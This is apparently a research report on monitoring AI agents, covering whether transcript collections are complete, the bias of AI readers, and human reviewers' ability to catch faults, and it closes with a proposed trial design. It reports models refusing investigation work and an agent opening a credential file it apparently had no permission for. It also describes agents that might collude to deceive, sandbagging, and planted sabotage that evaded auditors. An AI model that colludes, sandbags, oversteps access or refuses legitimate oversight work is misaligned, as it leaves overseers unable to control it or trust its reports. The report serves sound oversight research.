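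METR faced the same risk and found a good way to measure it. During its first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent search for the transcript each came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

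For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. When the investigators repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the collection, leaving one unexplained.

The test works because the message board is a separate record of what the agents did, and OpenAI hadn't used its contents to decide which transcripts to hand over. Other organisations could do the same with network logs, bills for computing time or lists of changed files, picking entries at random and checking that each has a matching transcript in the collection. In the payments run, a log of who had opened the credential file would show whether the summarizer had ever received the transcript in which the file was opened.

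### Whether a related model should do the reading

Few people who have tried to investigate agents at this scale think they can do without AI readers. Hall and Thompson call it "inescapable" that models will oversee other models, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. Albergotti, who doesn't propose going back to human readers either, argues that companies and governments have invested far too little in tools for monitoring AI, and that the job may need government-sized support.

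A narrower objection is about which model reads the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to analyse them, and nearly all the others ran on another OpenAI model. Critics say this arrangement might be tolerable today but would fail completely if models were really working together to deceive people, because the model doing the analysis might be one of them. METR makes much the same point, and adds that reading these transcripts might have put the idea of colluding with other agents into the analysis model's context.

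*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier output. A LessWrong post about the paper reports that the effect was strong when models judged actions they had actually produced and weaker for most pairs of different models. It also reports that telling a model who had taken the action made little difference. Similarly, METR found with MALT that telling monitors which model had produced a transcript didn't change how much sandbagging they caught.

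A company should therefore give the transcript to a fresh copy of the agent as a document to review, rather than ask the agent to grade its work in the same conversation. METR's analysis agents were already reading other agents' transcripts, which suggests that this bias explains only part of their leniency. If the rest came from reading one agent's version of events for a long time, a model from another company might be lenient too.

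*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) studied models that judged answers to questions. When a model had answered a question wrong, it tended to favour its own answer, and stronger models did this more than weaker ones when they were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the bias. If this carries over to transcripts, an AI reader related to the agent would be least reliable on mistakes it would also have made. In the payments run, a model that would also have opened the credential file may not flag another agent for doing so.

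The slop-vestigators benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison between companies' models. Its website logs came from OpenAI agents, and OpenAI's models were much less likely than other companies' models to suggest that the agents belonged to an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the researchers changed the names and network addresses in the logs so that the agents seemed to come from Anthropic. OpenAI's models were about as unlikely to suggest this as before. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 24% of the findings about the agents' origin in the altered logs, compared with 15% in the originals, but the researchers found no statistically significant bias toward any company.

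In a discussion of *How good are slop-vestigators*, the researchers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5% on average. OpenAI's models may need more evidence before they report a suspicion. But the altered logs kept the agents' writing style, so a model could still have recognised the agents despite their new names. Having another model paraphrase the messages would test that. The grader could also have favoured its own model family, because it was Claude Fable 5.1 and the top scorer was also a Claude model. The researchers scored 30 findings themselves and came close to the grader's scores on 26, but they had already seen those scores.

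A cleaner experiment would have models from two companies read transcripts from both, with planted events so that the right answers are known. These figures for the share of events missed are invented:

| | Company A's transcripts | Company B's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's reader | 40% | 25% |
| Company B's reader | 25% | 20% |

Company A's reader misses 15 percentage points more than Company B's reader on Company A's transcripts. It also misses 5 points more on Company B's transcripts, so it is probably a weaker reader in general. The remaining 10 points measure how much the two readers together favour their own companies' transcripts. Without both readers' miss rates on both sets of transcripts, nobody could tell favouritism from poor reading or difficult transcripts. In MALT, for example, all the staged sandbagging came from a Claude model. Claude monitors did rather poorly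 on the collection, but METR suspects that its prompt didn't suit them.

Using another company's model also has practical problems. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, which is why OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. It probably wouldn't want to send all 1,300 transcripts to a competitor. An outside model may also refuse the work. In the slop-vestigators benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate, and Opus 5 handed over to an older model partway through five of its six longer runs. METR also had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation, and a competitor might not agree to do the same.

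A company could start with a small random sample of transcripts that contains nothing too sensitive, and have its own model and an outsider's model read them. People would then review the transcripts on which the models disagree and a few on which they agree, since the same agent could fool both models.

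## Testing whether reviewers make better decisions

Even if an AI reader finds every serious event in the payments run, the developer could still put the service back into use too soon. They might skim past the line about the credential file, or read it and assume the agent had permission. To find out whether the AI reader's summaries and flags work, a laboratory has to give them to people and count how often those people make the right decision.

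### Measures that can improve while decisions don't

Researchers often check only whether a model agrees with importance labels, which they can do without recruiting reviewers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for monitors that point out decisions a user should verify. Part of it uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to find the decision that prompted it. Organizing the evidence for the monitor generally brought its answers closer to the labels, but the scores don't measure whether a user would have acted on the monitor's finding after reading it.

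Asking reviewers whether a tool helped is also easy, but their answers can be misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. For half the tasks, the participants used a standard display that showed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. For the other half, they used a new interface that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

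*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a similar test with 14 people. The standard display showed the agent's answer, its steps and links to its sources. The new tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages behind the answer and reopens them as the agent had them, with the agent's filters applied and the evidence highlighted.

| | Standard list of steps | With checklist | Source links | HANSEL |
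|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 42 of 56 | 46 of 56 |
| Agent's wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

According to counts implied by the published averages, people caught no more wrong answers with the checklist than without it, and the small gain came from accepting two more right answers. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the checklist (4.82) than without it (3.64). HANSEL's users rated it much better than source links for identifying problems (4.00 against 2.57 out of 5), yet they corrected only two more wrong answers.

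Both tools did save time. People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. Correct answers took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with source links. The samples are too small to rule out a real effect on accuracy. For HANSEL, the gain on wrong answers was 7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −18 to +32 even if we treat every answer as independent. Still, a lab that measured only confidence or satisfaction would have reported a clear success.

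### How reviewers miss faults

In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also with 12 people, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements, although the tasks differed between the two displays. Reviewers can miss a mistake in one step when the account of the process is tidy. The payments self-report is tidy in this way, since resolving a version conflict and then running tests is a sensible order of work.

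In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the researchers had the agent produce a defect that passed the visible tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

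The reviewers went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they recognized it. A log showing that a reviewer opened files and ran tests is therefore poor evidence of a good review. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

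Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. AI assistance may not reduce this effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that it increased developers' workload at every code size and level of experience, because they had to understand the code and also check the AI's account of it.

Reviewing afterwards is one of four kinds of oversight that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, along with setting limits in advance, planning with the agent and watching it work. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible didn't improve as much.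 Showing a reviewer the credential file may likewise not be enough unless it is also clear that the event calls for a decision.

### The closest test on long records

Most of these studies used tasks that took minutes. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used records of whole research projects, with file changes, commands, code and a final report. A human researcher had carried out ten projects honestly and produced 12 versions with deliberate flaws. Twenty-five people completed 104 audits of these records, each with 90 minutes of active work. They received two AI-written audits of every record, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

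After 90 minutes, the reviewers' AUC for telling flawed projects from honest ones was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They fully identified the planted problem in 27 of 155 chances (17%). For 16 of the 33 problems, no reviewer identified even part of the problem.

This is a harder test than most reviewers face, because an expert was trying to fool the auditors. Their experience also varied, and people with more knowledge of the field might do much better. A more basic limit for designing summaries is that every auditor received the same material, so the study can't show whether the AI-written audits helped, made no difference or misled them.

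### Automation bias and how to present a finding

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of looking for and weighing evidence. A transcript reviewer may believe a false statement in a summary, or may not look for a problem because the summary doesn't mention one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of involving a person.

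Showing reviewers quoted evidence has the best support. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, groups of about 70 people checked sentences on which an AI checker had low confidence, and each group saw a different part of the checker's output. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% for people working alone, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

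**Links to the source** make checking quicker, as HANSEL's users found, but may not make it more accurate. They also don't help reviewers find events that a summary omits. HANSEL looks for the pages needed to trace how the agent reached its answer, so it would leave out the credential file, which contributed nothing to the repaired service. A link can also seem to confirm a mistake. In the checklist study, a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even if it wasn't.

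There is only weak evidence that **a stated level of doubt** helps reviewers. People who saw the checker's verdict with a confidence score relied on it too much, although the scores were fairly accurate. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect on over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that expressing doubt in words may work better than using numbers.

Withholding the verdict until people have made a first decision can reduce over-reliance, according to other research that Jain and colleagues review. A transcript reviewer couldn't form a useful first opinion of 600 actions without help, so they would need some neutral material, such as the user's instructions and a list of commands extracted by code. The laboratory could then count how often seeing the verdict changed a wrong decision to a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

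### What nobody has tested on very long transcripts

For transcripts too long for a person to read in full, no published study has answered these questions:

- Do people decide better with a summary than with the same amount of time and the full transcript?
- Do links to evidence reduce the number of serious problems they miss?
- How often do people overlook a serious event that the summary does mention?
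- Does withholding the verdict help when the reviewer can't check everything alone?
- Do any benefits last after months of routine work?

### A trial a laboratory could run

A laboratory could answer the first three questions with a randomized trial. Suppose it starts with 24 long transcripts and makes two versions of each, one with a planted serious problem and one with a harmless event in the same place. Sixty reviewers each judge 12 different transcripts, half of them with a problem. For each case, the laboratory randomly gives the reviewer the full transcript, a summary, or the same summary with links to quoted evidence. Each reviewer gets four cases in each form, so that differences in skill between reviewers don't favour one form.

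The trial should show reviewers the summarizer's output unedited, including any omissions. If the researchers edited the summaries by hand, the trial would measure how well reviewers decide with summaries they won't have in practice.

Everyone has up to 30 minutes per case, and reviewers with the full transcript may search it. Each reviewer chooses an action, such as releasing the service, holding it for further checks or reporting the agent to the security team, and names the event behind the choice. They name the event because a reviewer could hold the payments service over a trivial formatting fault without learning about the credentials. Recording a provisional decision after 10 and 20 minutes, much as Shenoy and colleagues did at 30 and 60 minutes, would show what reviewers gain from more time.

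Reviewers shouldn't learn the right answers until they finish. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose afterward from 28% to 51%.

These invented results cover 240 reviews of each form, 120 with a serious problem and 120 without:

| | Full transcript | Summary | Summary with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
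| Serious problems missed | 66 (55%) | 72 (60%) | 48 (40%) |
| Sound work held back | 18 (15%) | 12 (10%) | 24 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Average time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |

Reviewers make as many correct decisions with the plain summary as with the full transcript, but they miss serious problems more often. Adding evidence to the summary cuts the share of serious problems missed by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32 if the reviews are independent. The true interval would be wider because the same people and transcripts appear repeatedly. Using more transcripts would narrow it more than having extra people judge the same ones. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another, so a trial with only a few cases could easily give an unrepresentative result.

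Half of the cases in the trial contain a serious problem, which is far more than in ordinary work. Before choosing a form, the laboratory should recalculate the results for its own base rate:

cost per review = base rate × share missed × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × share held back × cost of a delay + reviewing time

Suppose one transcript in 100 has a serious problem and holding back sound work wastes two hours:

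| Cost of a missed problem | Full transcript | Summary | Summary with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.52 hours | 0.78 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 6.30 hours | 6.40 hours | 4.70 hours |

When a missed problem loses a team 20 hours, the plain summary is best, even though reviewers who use it miss the most problems. The version with evidence becomes better than the plain summary when the loss reaches about 150 hours. A team checking routine code changes could therefore reasonably choose a different form from a team looking for stolen credentials, even after the same trial.

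This calculation assumes that people check just as carefully when problems are rare, which is doubtful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. A second round with a problem in one case out of 20 would show how much attention drops.

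The laboratory should also distinguish problems that the summary omitted from problems that it included but the reviewer overlooked. If the summary omitted 60 of the 72 missed problems, the summarizer needs more training. If it included 60 of them, training the summarizer to include more problems would help little, and the laboratory should change how the summary presents them.

Finally, the trial needs a comparison with an AI model that decides alone. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the best models probably found more of the planted problems than people did, so a laboratory can't assume that a reviewer improves accuracy.

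### Who sets the right answer

Somebody still has to decide what a reviewer should do about each planted problem and check the supposedly clean versions for real ones. Other reviewers with 30 minutes each can't do this, since they would tend to miss the same events. If they all overlooked the credential file, the one person who found it would lose points.

Experts with as much time as they need come closest to the decision a well-informed reviewer would make. They should work from the full transcript, without seeing the summary being tested, and be free to run the code and question the system's owners. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes labelling long transcripts as exhausting and error-prone, so the experts should spread the work over several days.

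At least two experts should independently decide the right action, then see the list of planted events in case they missed one. Combining reports helped in a study by Shenoy and colleagues, where taking the best answer from two audits of each project raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%. But all the human and AI reports together never fully identified 13 of the 33 planted problems, so expert review can't replace planting problems. If the experts still disagree about the right action after discussion, the laboratory should report that case separately, because a reviewer who makes either decision isn't clearly wrong.

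### Testing again after a change

A trial result applies to one combination of agent, summarizer, task and reviewers. When the summarizer changes, the laboratory can reuse the transcripts and the experts' answers if it has kept them out of training, but it needs new reviewers because the old ones may remember the cases. A quick first step is to count how many planted events the new summaries mention. The laboratory can reject the new summarizer without a trial if coverage falls sharply, but if coverage rises it still has to test the summaries with people, because reviewers may not read the parts that mention the extra events.

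A new agent requires new transcripts, even if the tasks stay the same, because it may explain itself more persuasively, make different mistakes or leave fewer traces of them. Moving from code repair to purchasing, for example, also changes which experts are suitable, what counts as a serious problem and how much harm a missed one does.

Reviewers' performance can change even when the software stays the same. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker stopped helping raters once practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. A laboratory could watch for such changes by adding a few planted cases to the ordinary queue each month. It would tell reviewers about this beforehand and make sure that no decision on a planted case affects a live system.
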